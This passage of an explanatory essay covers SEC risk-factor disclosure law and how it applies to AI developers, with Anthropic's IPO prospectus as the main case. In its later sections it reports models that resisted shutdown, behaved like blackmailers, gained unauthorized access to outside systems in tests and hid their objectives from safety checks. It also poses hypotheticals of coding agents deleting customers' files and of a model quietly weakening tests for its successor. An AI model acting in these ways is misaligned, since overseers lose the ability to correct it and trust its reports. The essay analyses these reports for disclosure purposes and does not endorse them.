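Item 105, reproduced in FindLaw's *(Item 105) Risk factors*, requires the company to organize its risks logically under headings and give each one a subcaption that adequately describes it. "A safety failure could force us to withdraw our main product" would probably meet that standard, but "AI safety" probably would not. The company must also explain concisely, in plain English, how each risk affects it or its shares. If it includes generic risks, which the rule discourages, it must put them last, under the caption "General Risk Factors."

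If the risk factor discussion runs past 15 pages, the company must add a bulleted or numbered summary of the principal risks, no longer than two pages, near the front of the document. A frontier developer has to condense heavily to meet that limit. Chakravorti counted 69,800 words on risk in Anthropic's filing, so a two-page summary of perhaps 1,000 words would have about one word for every seventy in the full section.

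According to Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform*, Atkins recalled that regulators had two or three pages in mind when the SEC extended risk factors to annual and quarterly reports in 2005. He now describes the result as disclosure "written by lawyers for lawyers." In a February speech reported in Bloomberg Law's *SEC's Atkins Looks to Narrow Company Risk Factor Disclosures* (2026), he blamed the length on fear of lawsuits brought with hindsight, which leads companies to list "nearly every conceivable contingency." Jones Day notes that he and Moloney have suggested a standard set of baseline risks and a new safe harbor from liability. How much the safe harbor would help depends on its scope. A company that omitted a generic risk such as bad weather would benefit, but the SEC might not extend the protection to a company whose warning misled investors about present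 conditions.

### How a warning protects the company

Companies write long risk sections partly because a good warning is a legal defense. Under the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, as the law firm Katten summarizes it, investors cannot sue over a forward-looking statement if it came with sufficient cautionary language specific to the risk in question. Skadden (2026) describes the doctrine as an additional protection alongside the statutory safe harbor. A company relies on the doctrine for its first prospectus, which the safe harbor does not cover.

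Suppose a developer forecasts in its prospectus that it will release its next model in the first half of 2027. The model fails a safety test, the release slips to December, the shares fall and buyers sue. The company cites a risk factor in which it said that it releases models only after they pass certain tests, that this requirement had delayed an earlier model by three months, and that a delay would reduce its sales. A court reads the forecast and the warning together and asks whether a reasonable investor could still have treated the date as dependable. If not, the forecast was immaterial and the claim fails, even under Section 11. A bare warning that "product releases may be delayed" would be a much weaker defense.

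Under the safe harbor, a company whose warnings were inadequate can still win if the plaintiff fails to prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. The bespeaks caution doctrine has no such fallback, so the quality of the warnings matters more in an IPO than in a later 10-K. Neither protection would help a developer whose managers knew, when they published the date, that the model had failed the test, because the failure would be a present fact.

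A company can also argue that its investors knew about the danger because it was in the filing. Levine paraphrases this defense as "it was right there on page 73 of our annual report" and says it doesn't work that often. In his example, the company warned on page 73 that it depends on its chief executive, but didn't tell investors what the chief executive had done.

### Warnings that could fit any company

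In *Slayton v. American Express* (2010), the Second Circuit (the federal appeals court that covers New York) required companies that invoke the safe harbor to show that their cautionary language "was not boilerplate and conveyed substantive information." According to Katten, a warning that "consumer demand may fall" would probably not qualify.

On April 30, 2026, a federal judge in Manhattan held in *Baxter v. MongoDB* that MongoDB's risk warnings were specific to the company and protected its forecasts. MongoDB sells access to database software, and customers of its main product, Atlas, pay according to how much they use. The company reorganized its sales force, and investors claimed it had hidden that, as a result, many new workloads (the applications that customers run on the database) were growing slowly or not at all. MongoDB had warned that customers might "consume our MongoDB Atlas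 offering more slowly than we expect." It had also disclosed that some customers had already declined to renew or expand their use, for reasons such as tighter budgets and competing products.

The judge dismissed only part of the complaint, according to Ruscoe (2026) in *Software Co. MongoDB To Face Narrowed Investor Claims*, although Katten describes it as dismissed. Grabar Law Office (2026), a firm seeking MongoDB shareholders as clients, lists statements that survived, including the chief executive's remarks that the company was "acquiring high-quality workloads" and that consumption trends had been steady for several quarters. Those remarks described the present, so a warning about the future could not cure them. The case has moved to discovery, in which the two sides exchange evidence, according to Kessler Topaz Meltzer & Check's *MongoDB, Inc. (NASDAQ: MDB) Securities Fraud Class Action*.

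An AI developer could expect the same division. A detailed warning that business customers may cut back after a safety failure would protect its revenue forecast, but not an executive who tells analysts that customers are happy with the model's reliability while complaints are accumulating.

### Leaving out the size of the risk

A warning can be specific and correct about a risk's direction and cause, and still mislead. Hesai makes LiDAR sensors, which use lasers to help vehicles detect their surroundings. It sold them for driverless vehicles at high margins, and was moving toward driver-assistance systems for ordinary cars, where margins were lower. In its IPO prospectus, Hesai presented its gross margin as a competitive strength. It also warned that the newer sensors had "much lower selling prices" and that it expected its gross margin to fall as shipments grew.

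In February 2026 Judge Colleen McMahon ruled in *Wong v. Hesai* that the investors' claim could proceed, even though she accepted that the company's warnings were not boilerplate and went "a long way" toward informing investors. The investors complained that Hesai had not disclosed the existing gap between the two margins. McMahon found it plausible that the gap was "so severe" that the change in products would materially alter the company's profitability, according to Bloomberg Law's *Driver Assistance Tech Maker Must Battle Investor's IPO Claims* (2026). She dismissed some of the other claims.

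A hypothetical example shows why the gap matters. Suppose a company's older product earns a 60% margin and falls from 80% of sales to 30%, while a newer product makes up the rest. If the newer product earns a 55% margin, the overall margin falls from 59% to 56.5%. If it earns 25%, the overall margin falls from 53% to 35.5%. "Lower margins" accurately describes both cases, but an investor would pay quite different prices for the company in each.

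The phrase "our safeguards sometimes fail" creates the same difficulty, since it would be accurate whether they failed once in a million requests or once in ten. But the ruling does not require anyone to invent a number. McMahon treated the margin gap as an alleged present fact that Hesai could have looked up in its own accounts, and a developer's measured failure rate is the same kind of fact. The developer cannot look up the probability that its models will one day cause a catastrophe, and it can say that it has no reliable way to estimate it.

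### Risks that have already happened

Most of the recent litigation concerns risk factors that say something "may" happen when it allegedly already has. In *Alphabet* (2021), a bug had exposed the data of people using Google+, Google's social network, over three years. Google found the bug in 2018, and its executives chose not to tell the public. Alphabet, Google's parent, had already warned investors that privacy concerns could harm its business, and its next two quarterly reports stated that its risk factors had not materially changed. The Ninth Circuit held that the risk had "ripened into actual harm" when employees discovered the bug, because the company then faced a new risk that the discovery would become public.

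In *Facebook* (2023), the Ninth Circuit went slightly further. Facebook had warned that outsiders might improperly obtain its users' data when it already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had done so. The company argued that it had not known of any harm to its reputation when it filed. The court said the breach itself made the warning misleading, whether or not that harm had followed. The Supreme Court heard argument in November 2024 but dismissed the case two weeks later without ruling on it.

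The Second Circuit reached a similar result in August 2025 in a case against the exercise bike maker Peloton. Peloton had warned that it might have to discount excess inventory. Investors plausibly alleged that it already had excess inventory and was discounting it. National Law Review observed that the legal principle was not new and treated the decision as a reminder to companies to keep their risk disclosures up to date.

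Judge Jon Newman dissented. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that he thought the statements were not misleading in light of other information investors had, and that he was highly confident the suit would fail for lack of proof of intent. On remand, Judge Andrew Carter dismissed the suit in *Robeco Capital Growth Funds SICAV v. Peloton Interactive, Inc.*, finding no strong inference of scienter. The executives had made most of the suspicious share sales before the period still at issue. They had stopped selling more than six weeks before the bad news came out, and so kept shares that then lost value. Jenner & Block (2026), the firm that defended Peloton, announced the dismissal on September 4 and noted that the investors could ask until September 28 to amend their complaint.

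Peloton avoided liability, at least for a time, because its investors had sued under Rule 10b-5. If the same warning had appeared in an IPO prospectus, investors suing under Section 11 would not have needed to show what the executives intended.

Judge Salvador Mendoza's 2026 opinion in *Constr. Laborers Pension Trust v. Funko Inc.* gives the fullest treatment of the problem. Funko sells vinyl figurines of film and television characters, and figurines that go out of fashion become "dead inventory." In four filings during 2022, Funko warned that it "could have excess inventory" that it might need to store, write down or discard. It cited a $16.8 million write-down from 2019 as an example.

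The investors alleged that by then Funko had lost control of a new warehouse in Arizona, where workers were tracking stock with spreadsheets and handwritten notes. Workers searched for misplaced goods 50 times a day in the spring and 120 times a day by June. Between 300 and 500 rented shipping containers sat in the parking lot, and by August the warehouse was 50 days behind on orders. The shares fell 59% the day after Funko's November report, and the company later wrote down between $30 million and $36 million of inventory.

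Mendoza held that the inventory warnings were plausibly misleading and that the safe harbor did not cover them. A warning that something might happen implies that it has not happened yet, which is a claim about the present. Funko made matters worse by citing 2019 as its example, because this gave the impression that 2022 was different. The reasoning is weakest for the first of the four filings, which Funko made in March, a month before the warehouse opened. The opinion does not analyze that filing separately.

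The court found that one of Funko's warnings, about delays in replacing its inventory software, was not misleading because the company had already disclosed a first delay. In August, Funko disclosed that it had postponed the remaining steps to 2023, then warned of what would follow if the upgrade resulted in "further delays." In the same report, it warned that a failure to operate its current software effectively could disrupt its business, but it did not disclose any existing trouble. The court let the claim over that warning proceed.

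The court also held that investors can show that a warning was misleading without showing that the company knew it was. Knowledge matters only for scienter. If courts apply that reasoning to Section 11, which does not require scienter, a developer could be liable for writing that an event "may" happen when its engineers had already seen it happen, even if nobody who signed the prospectus knew.

### The view that warnings concern only the future

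The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, took the contrary view in *Bondali v. Yum! Brands* (2015). Yum, the owner of KFC, had warned that food-safety problems could hurt its business. Shareholders sued, alleging that tests had already found drug residues in chicken from its suppliers in China. The court upheld the dismissal, reasoning that risk disclosures are "inherently prospective in nature" and not meant to inform investors about harms "currently affecting the company."

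Business groups have made related arguments about *Funko*. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that many courts had treated risk disclosures as forward-looking statements under the safe harbor, and predicted that the decision would be controversial. SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, filed a brief when Funko asked for a rehearing (SIFMA, *Construction Laborers Pension Trust of Greater St. Louis v. Funko*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit refused on September 2. It also added a passage to its opinion calling the case clearer than *Facebook* or *Alphabet*, because the harm to Funko's business had already happened and was continuing.

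*Bondali* has some support in the wording of Item 105, which requires companies to discuss what makes an investment risky, not to list past incidents. But it fits poorly with how people read warnings. A seller who says that the basement could flood, while a foot of water stands in it, has misled the buyer. The better objection to the Ninth Circuit's approach is that "may" does not always imply that something has yet to happen. Every large company suffers attempted hacks, and everyone who uses a chatbot knows that it sometimes states falsehoods, so few investors would read a warning about either as a claim that it had never occurred. Newman's dissent in *Peloton* rested on a similar point about what investors already knew.

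A developer's lawyers cannot safely rely on *Bondali*. The decision is unpublished, so it does not bind later panels even in the Sixth Circuit, and investors would more likely sue a San Francisco company in California or New York. However, decisions upholding fraud claims based on the text of a risk warning are "relatively uncommon," according to a 2024 ruling in the SEC's case against the software company SolarWinds, which Katten quotes. The SEC is unlikely to bring many such claims at present, according to *Forward-Looking Statements* (2026), a blog post for securities lawyers, but private plaintiffs still bring them.

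Deciding when an AI risk has "happened" can be hard, because a model might evade its monitors first in a laboratory test, then on a customer's system, and only later in a way that causes a loss. *Alphabet* and *Facebook* suggest that evasion on a customer's system would count, since in both cases the court looked at the underlying failure and not at the financial harm. It is less clear whether the laboratory test would count, particularly if researchers designed it to provoke the behavior. A drafter can avoid the question by reporting what happened in the test and using "could" only for the loss that has not occurred.

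### A drafting exercise

Consider the sentence "our models may behave in unintended ways," in the prospectus of an imaginary developer with annual revenue of $10 billion. About 40% of that revenue comes from coding agents, which are AI systems that write and change software on a customer's computers. Over the past year customers reported 31 cases in which an agent deleted files without permission. After the worst case, a customer that provides 5% of the company's revenue stopped using the agents for six weeks:

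$10 billion × 5% × 6/52 ≈ $58 million in lost sales

The sentence has all three failures that investors alleged or courts described in the cases above. Any AI developer and most makers of ordinary software could have written it. It doesn't indicate how serious the problem could be, since "unintended ways" covers both a clumsy paragraph and the loss of a customer's records. It uses "may" for something that customers have already reported 31 times. It also doesn't explain how the risk affects the company, which Item 105 requires.

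The first step is to name the behavior, the product and the consequence for the business.

> *Illustration, step 1:* Our coding agents may delete customers' files without permission. Coding agents provide about 40% of our revenue. If an agent deletes important files, customers could sue us or stop using our products, and we might have to withdraw a model while we correct it.

This version is no longer boilerplate, and it satisfies Item 105. But in one way it is riskier for the company than the original. The phrase "unintended ways" implied almost nothing about the present, while a reader may well infer from this version that no agent has yet deleted a customer's files. The second step corrects that inference.

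> *Illustration, step 2:* Our coding agents have deleted customers' files without permission, and we expect this to happen again. One large customer stopped using our agents for several weeks as a result. Coding agents provide about 40% of our revenue. Further deletions could lead customers to sue us or stop using our products, or lead us to withdraw a model while we correct it.

"Further cases" now shows that some cases have already occurred, as "further delays" did for Funko. The disclosure still doesn't give the size, a problem Hesai's investors would recognize. Readers must guess the figures behind "one large customer" and "several weeks", so the third step adds them from the company's records.

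> *Illustration, step 3:* Our coding agents sometimes delete customers' files without permission. In the 12 months to September 30, 2026, customers reported 31 cases to us. After the most serious case, a customer that provides about 5% of our revenue stopped using our agents for six weeks, which cost us about $58 million in sales. We have not eliminated the problem. In tests we designed to provoke this behavior, our current model deleted files without permission in 12 of 4,000 runs. We do not know how often it happens in ordinary use, because customers may not notice or report every case. Coding agents provide about 40% of our revenue. A more serious case could lead customers to sue us or stop using our products, or lead us to withdraw the model.

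Without the words "designed to provoke this behavior", the test result could mislead readers. Twelve in 4,000 is 0.3%. If customers gave the agents 2 million tasks a day, a reader who took 0.3% as the normal rate would expect 6,000 deletions a day. That estimate might be far too high. If the tests had copied ordinary use, the estimate might be about right, and the company would have to explain why it had heard of only 31 cases in a year.

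The final version also uses more than a hundred words to replace a seven-word sentence. If the lawyers expanded every risk this way, the section would grow well beyond the length Atkins already considers too long, so they have to save this detail for the most important risks and cut the generic ones. They also have to keep it current, because the figure of 31 will be out of date by the next quarterly report, and Alphabet got into trouble by repeating an old warning after the facts had changed.

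The method works less well for a catastrophe that has never happened, because there are no cases to count or lost sales to report. The developer can still take the second and third steps with the facts it has, such as how often testers got past its safeguards, whether it has ever delayed a model because of a test, and how much of a large claim its insurance would cover.

### Warnings that are too precise

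A specific warning can mislead investors where a vague one would not. A Manhattan judge gave an example, quoted by Katten, in a 2018 case against the drug company Mylan. A warning that "input prices may rise next quarter" would not lead a reasonable investor to think that every price had been flat or falling until then. But a warning that the price of the main input "may rise above $5 next quarter" implies that the price today is $4.99 or less, which is misleading if it is already $6.

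A developer would make the same mistake if it warned that the share of dangerous requests getting past its safeguards "may exceed 1%" when its own latest test had put the figure at 4%. In *Hesai*, the company got into trouble for giving too little detail, but there too the disclosure was misleading because of what investors would conclude about the present. The developer can avoid both problems by stating the current figure, with its date and measurement method, and leaving thresholds out of the warning.

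Detail can also help attackers. The judge in the SolarWinds case accepted that a company need not describe its risks "with maximum specificity," partly because hostile readers could exploit the information. The concern is at least as serious for a developer whose models might help someone make a weapon. In most cases the developer can leave out the method of attack without misleading anyone. An investor needs to know how often outside testers got past the safeguards (say, in 3 of 40 attempts) and what a real failure would cost the company, but does not need the testers' prompts.

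The choice is harder when the result would help an attacker, for instance by showing which model is easiest to misuse while the weakness has not been fixed. The developer can fix the weakness before it publishes the result, though this may mean postponing the offering if the registration statement is about to become effective. Otherwise, it can disclose that a serious weakness exists and what it could cost, without saying which model has it. But the less it discloses about the weakness, the closer it comes to the sort of warning that did not protect Hesai.

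## What AI developers' prospectuses say about catastrophic risk

Anthropic had to apply these drafting rules to a danger that companies do not normally put in a prospectus, the possible end of humanity. Its risk factors are also unusually long. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) counts 93 pages of them in a 335-page document, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's document of more than 250. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts Anthropic's risk factors at 69,800 words and those of Meta, which went public in 2012 as Facebook, at 15,600.

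The length of a risk section is, by itself, weak evidence of candor. By Mills' count, the quantum computing company Quantinuum used 50,400 words, though its machines are not seen as a threat to human survival. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, a University of Florida professor who studies IPOs, says that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Much of Anthropic's section covers familiar risks, such as losing key staff or failing to buy enough computing power.

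### Fact and possibility

Courts have found it misleading to warn that an event "may" happen when it already has. The table therefore separates what Anthropic presented as fact in its October 26 filing from what it presented as possible. It uses the wording reported in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), Nolan, Ortutay and Mills. "Misaligned" behavior is behavior that conflicts with what a model's developers intended.

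| Danger | Presented as fact | Presented as possible | Consequence for the business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or catastrophe | People inside and outside Anthropic have raised concerns | Advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks | Backlash, regulation and damage to reputation after an incident at any developer |
| Misuse | Attackers have used AI in major cyberattacks; some users have got around safeguards | Greater harm, for example through biology | Harm to the company if its safeguards fail |
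| Misaligned behavior in internal use | Anthropic's models write much of its code and do a growing share of its research | The models could undermine that work or escape intended controls | Damage to the company's systems and later models |
| Measuring alignment | Models have become better at getting around some safety techniques | Anthropic's ability to measure alignment may decline | Indirect: harder to judge whether a model is fit to sell |
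| Capability outpacing safety | AI contributes to Anthropic's own research | Models may improve faster than safeguards | More incidents, regulatory intervention, damage to reputation |
| Limits of insurance | | Insurers may be unable to cover a catastrophe | Losses that Anthropic would bear itself |
| Political retaliation | The Pentagon has designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk | The government may single it out again | Delayed or lost sales, tougher contract terms |

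### One sentence on extinction

Anthropic wrote the best-known warning, a single sentence that ABC News quotes in full. The company said that "concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers," regulators, policymakers and people in the industry. The concern is that "sufficiently advanced AI systems" could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers build and run them without appropriate safeguards. Anthropic added that the danger is greatest if people misuse, copy or weaponize the systems, or let them act with a high degree of autonomy.

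In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's leading criticism is of how the filing treats existential risk. He complains that the subject comes up "briefly only in the passive voice" and that Anthropic treats most alignment problems as prosaic. He thinks the company wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business.

He is right about this sentence. It has 61 words, less than 0.1% of the risk section, although the subject comes up again elsewhere. Taken literally, it states only that some people have raised concerns, which would be true even if everyone who signed the prospectus thought those concerns were baseless. It also refers to AI systems in general, whereas Semafor's September parody of the coming risk factors warned that "the company's products" might bring about the collapse of civilization.

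Anthropic's language about benefits contrasts fairly sharply with its language about extinction. The company told investors "we believe" that abundant AI "will rapidly transform every sector of the global economy," but it presented extinction as something other people were concerned AI "could" cause. However, it was about as conditional about curing disease as about extinction, writing that AI "could" bring cures for major diseases within reach "if managed well."

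Anthropic has a reasonable defense for using the passive, because a prospectus gives the position of a company and its directors, and Anthropic may not have a single view on the probability of extinction. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, put it above 10% within the decade, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026). Other serious researchers put the figure near zero. Writing "we believe there is a 15% chance" would have given a false impression of agreement and precision.

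But Anthropic could have cited its chief executive's public estimate of the risk, 10% to 25%, without choosing a number of its own. Anyone can check that he gave that estimate. Leaving it out was probably not a legal problem, since it was already part of the total mix of information, but the omission made the sentence much less informative for someone who had never read an interview with him.

Hubinger also said that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence," meaning AI far more capable than people. That is harder to reconcile with the sentence about what could happen without "appropriate safeguards," which suggests that developers know what those safeguards would be. An investor would still struggle to base a half-truth claim on that sentence, because Anthropic warned in the same section that its safeguards are incomplete and that its models may outgrow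 them. Hubinger thinks the risk from current models is low, citing the company's risk report, but worries about future systems that can improve themselves.

### Warnings about Anthropic's own models

Anthropic was much more direct about what its models already do. It wrote that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could meaningfully help people trying to develop chemical, biological or other dangerous weapons, and that it expects the same of future models. According to Mills, Anthropic also disclosed that AI models, including its own, have behaved in ways that resemble blackmail and have tried to resist being shut down. It reported that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests.

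Anthropic also chose its tenses carefully in the warning about safeguards. It wrote that they "have been and may in the future again be circumvented." The words "have been" and "again" show that this has already happened, so investors should not infer that it is only a future risk, the inference that got Funko into trouble. The warning does not state how often people get past the safeguards or what they obtain, and the investors in *Hesai* sued over a missing figure of roughly this kind. Anthropic could reply that a determined investor can find the numbers, because it publishes many test results in technical reports on its models.

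In its passage on internal use, Anthropic said that its models write a large and growing share of its code and "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research." Misaligned behavior could therefore "introduce vulnerabilities into our systems or into the training of future models," or lead models to operate outside the company's intended controls.

"Vulnerabilities" sounds like an ordinary software problem. The process Anthropic described is stranger than that:

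1. The company asks a model to help write the tests and training code for its successor.
2. If the model is misaligned, it may weaken a test or alter the training data, and human reviewers may miss the change among thousands of others.
3. The successor passes the weakened test, goes to work on the next model, and the flaw spreads.

Mills reports a related warning that speed alone could put autonomous work beyond what human reviewers can monitor. The passage describes quite specifically how a developer could lose control of its own models, though Mowshowitz's complaint about prosaic treatment is fair as a comment on tone.

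Anthropic also disclosed that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result." A hypothetical example shows why this could mislead investors. Suppose that an older model misbehaves in 10 of 100 test tasks and evaluators catch 8 of them. A newer model misbehaves in 20 tasks but hides it better, so the evaluators catch only 4:

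Measured misbehavior: 8% → 4%

Actual misbehavior: 10% → 20%

The published score has improved even though the model has become twice as bad. If the developer reported the fall from 8% to 4% in a later 10-K, the measurement would be accurate, but an investor could still call it a half-truth if the company knew its tests were catching less.

The words "may decline" carry their own legal risk. Anthropic presented the cause, better concealment, as a fact and the effect as a possibility. If its researchers had already concluded by November 18 that their measurements were getting worse, investors could compare the wording with Funko's inventory warnings, but "may" was accurate if the researchers were unsure.

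### Racing ahead of the safeguards

Anthropic warned that its models may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. It listed safety incidents, regulatory intervention and damage to its reputation as possible results. According to Ortutay, Anthropic also warned that, with AI now contributing to its research, progress could go "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models."

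Mowshowitz describes the core of the business plan Anthropic presented to investors as "closing the loop," or having AI improve AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. But Hubinger, who heads Anthropic's alignment research, thinks future systems with this ability could kill everyone. Mills sees a similar tension between the company's safety commitments and the pressure public shareholders will put on it to build better models than its competitors.

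How Anthropic would resolve that tension is material even to investors who aren't concerned about extinction, because shareholders could lose a great deal of money if the company delayed a profitable model for a year on safety grounds. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic downplayed both the danger and its willingness to accept such losses. He takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators working inside the company, but will otherwise limit the pace of its development only together with the rest of the industry.

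His criticism fits a difficulty Anthropic faces. Buyers who mainly want profit may worry that it will sacrifice too much for safety, while those who share its mission may worry that it will sacrifice too little. Vague wording reassures both groups, but the company could later disappoint one of them and give that group a reason to sue.

### Insurance and fixed costs

Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The company gave no dollar figure for such an incident. For shareholders, the warning means that a liability could wipe out the company's entire value.

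Anthropic's computing contracts would make a long safety shutdown more expensive. Mills reports that some of them require minimum payments regardless of demand, and that failing to meet certain obligations could trigger defaults under other agreements and force early repayment of debt. She puts the commitments at $750 billion, while Mowshowitz puts them at roughly $800 billion.

Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month. Suppose that a safety failure forced the company to withdraw models that earn half of that, for three months:

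3 × $5.6 billion × 50% = $8.4 billion in lost revenue

Anthropic would also have to keep paying for computing power that it was not using. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion before the offering, enough to make these payments during a short shutdown. But that is only about a sixth of its total commitments, so it might not be able to afford a shutdown lasting years. Losing a major customer could strain its finances further. Anthropic disclosed that it depends on a small number of customers for much of its revenue, and Ortutay names SpaceX and Microsoft among them.

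Anthropic warned that "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI" could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation, even if its own models were not involved. This warning is useful to investors because Anthropic's own precautions would not remove the risk.

### The risk of warning people

Some of Anthropic's warnings concern its views on AI safety rather than its technology. It told investors that those views could expose it to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026) quotes another phrase, "disproportionately or selectively targeted," and reports Axios' observation that the filing doesn't name the president. The same report found no sign that Anthropic planned to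 change its behavior.

By October, much of this had already happened. Nolan recounts that President Trump said in February that he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to permit all lawful uses of it, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing.

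Anthropic warned that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers might delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra contractual protections. These consequences are more concrete than any it described for the risk of extinction. Investors can use a court ruling and a list of federal contracts to roughly estimate the loss from the dispute, but they have almost no basis for estimating the cost of a rogue model.

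Chakravorti also quotes Anthropic's warning that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation." A plaintiff could, for example, cite Amodei's estimate to argue that Anthropic knew its product was dangerous when it released it.

### Candid or muted

Journalists mostly treated the filing as a remarkable admission. Mills called it "an unusually candid warning," and Nolan called its risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026) described the list of risks as unusually exhaustive. Brian Mulberry, a strategist at Zacks Investment Research, credited the disclosures to the rules of US capital markets, which require companies to set out their risks clearly.

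The quoted text supports these readers on the near-term dangers. Few companies volunteer that their products have shown abilities useful for making weapons, or that the tests for judging those products may be getting less reliable. Mowshowitz has the better argument on extinction, where Anthropic wrote more cautiously than its chief executive speaks. The sentence on existential risk gives no time frame, but according to Ortutay, Amodei warned in September that within a year, perhaps in as little as six months, AI might be able to direct enough agents to seize control of the whole internet.

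An honest drafter might produce the same pattern, because Anthropic has test results and records of circumvented safeguards but no record of an extinction. But the pattern also suits the company commercially. Ortutay observes that AI's enormous risk, combined with its enormous potential, is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point, because the company courts business customers by emphasizing safety. A warning that AI is powerful enough to be dangerous can help sell both the shares and the product, whereas an estimate that the company's own work has a 10% chance of killing investors and customers probably wouldn't.

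### The predicted translation

In early September, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over AI risk and Hubinger, its head of alignment science, publicly agreed with him, State of AI considered how the company would describe that risk to the SEC. It argued that using the staff's own terms would give plaintiffs and hostile senators a document conceding that the core product might be catastrophically dangerous, while underplaying the risk would make the filing contradict what Hubinger had said. The article predicted a "translation," in which Anthropic would describe the danger as a matter of regulation, reputation and liability.

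That prediction was about half right. In its warnings, Anthropic did translate the danger into lists of consequences close to the ones the article expected. But it also used the words "existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that some of the concern came from inside the company. It did not adopt Hubinger's estimate of the danger.

A prospectus that only described human extinction would not have satisfied Item 105, so translating catastrophic risk into business risk is not in itself a sign of evasion. It matters more whether the translation leaves out information that an investor could have used. For weapons-related abilities it left out fairly little, since Anthropic disclosed the underlying fact as well as the possible damage to its business. For extinction it left out the probability, the time frame and the lack of a plan, at least in the sentence that names the risk.

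### SpaceX and the Hong Kong listings

SpaceX is the closest American comparison because it owns xAI, a frontier developer that competes with Anthropic, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) notes. Its 38 pages of risk factors had to cover rockets and satellites as well as AI. The difference in length is probably because AI is one of several businesses at SpaceX and nearly the whole of Anthropic. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has warned for years that AI could threaten humanity, so the difference is unlikely to reflect a belief among the company's leaders that AI is harmless.

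The two companies also depend on each other. *Anthropic's S-1*, written by the investment site Augment while Anthropic's draft was still confidential, notes that SpaceX's filing revealed a reported contract for Anthropic to buy computing power from xAI at $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year. If a safety failure shut Anthropic down, SpaceX could lose a large customer and also face any new rules that followed. Catastrophic risk at one developer can therefore be an ordinary commercial risk in another's prospectus.

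The two filings have more in common on politics. *Anthropic warns government pressure could hurt customer ties ahead of IPO* (The News International, 2026) notes that companies, especially government contractors, often warn about shifts in regulation, and cites SpaceX's filing as an example. Anthropic's warning was less routine because the company was already in court against the government.

Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese developers that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, wrote their prospectuses under Hong Kong law, which holds directors liable for untrue statements. But Hong Kong has no general system of class actions, so a company there has less reason than a US company to list every danger as protection against lawsuits. Both developers had serious conventional risks to disclose. The US government had put Zhipu on the Entity List, which restricts its access to American technology,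 and Disney and other film studios had sued MiniMax for copyright infringement.

Mills calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to "such existential extremes" in its risk factors. If she is right, none of these three earlier prospectuses went as far. That does not show that the companies that filed them considered their models safer, because Anthropic had many public statements by its executives about catastrophe to reconcile with its prospectus. A developer whose executives say little about catastrophe in public does not have to do this.

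### From the draft to the final prospectus

Anthropic planned to include the extinction warning at least four weeks before the public filing. Reuters' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) reported the plan on September 28 and quoted the same phrase about catastrophic or existential risks, so the phrase stayed in the draft through the last month of writing and SEC review.

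AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* describes SEC procedures that also required Anthropic to publish the confidential drafts it had been sending the agency since June. Comparing them would show whether Anthropic wrote the words "within our organization" before or after Hubinger and Coxon spoke out in September.

Anthropic could still amend the filing after October 26. The filing did not contain results for the third quarter, which had ended on September 30, and this drew immediate criticism. Some critics accused Anthropic of hiding the results because revenue had grown 45% in three months, which was slow by its standards. Mowshowitz thought 26 days was too short to prepare figures to the standard of an S-1, and he expected the next amendment to include them along with the price. The omission matters for Section 11 only if Anthropic had not corrected it by November 18.

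After publicly filing its registration statement, Anthropic had 23 days to add any new safety test result or incident before the statement took effect.

The SEC staff's comments on the drafts are not yet public. The agency releases its letters and the company's replies no sooner than 20 business days after a registration statement becomes effective, which means December 17 at the earliest. Staff often ask companies to remove reassuring language from risk factors, or to state plainly that an event described as hypothetical has occurred. The letters may therefore show whether Anthropic chose to write "have been" about its safeguards or the SEC asked for it.

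## Getting safety knowledge from staff into the filing

The officers who sign a developer's filings do not run its safety tests. A researcher may discover that a model has hidden its reasoning from a monitor, and the finance chief may sign a 10-Q days later without having heard about it. The SEC requires listed companies to have a system for getting such information to these officers, and it has penalized a company for a poor system without accusing it of misleading anyone.

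### Disclosure controls and the officers' certifications

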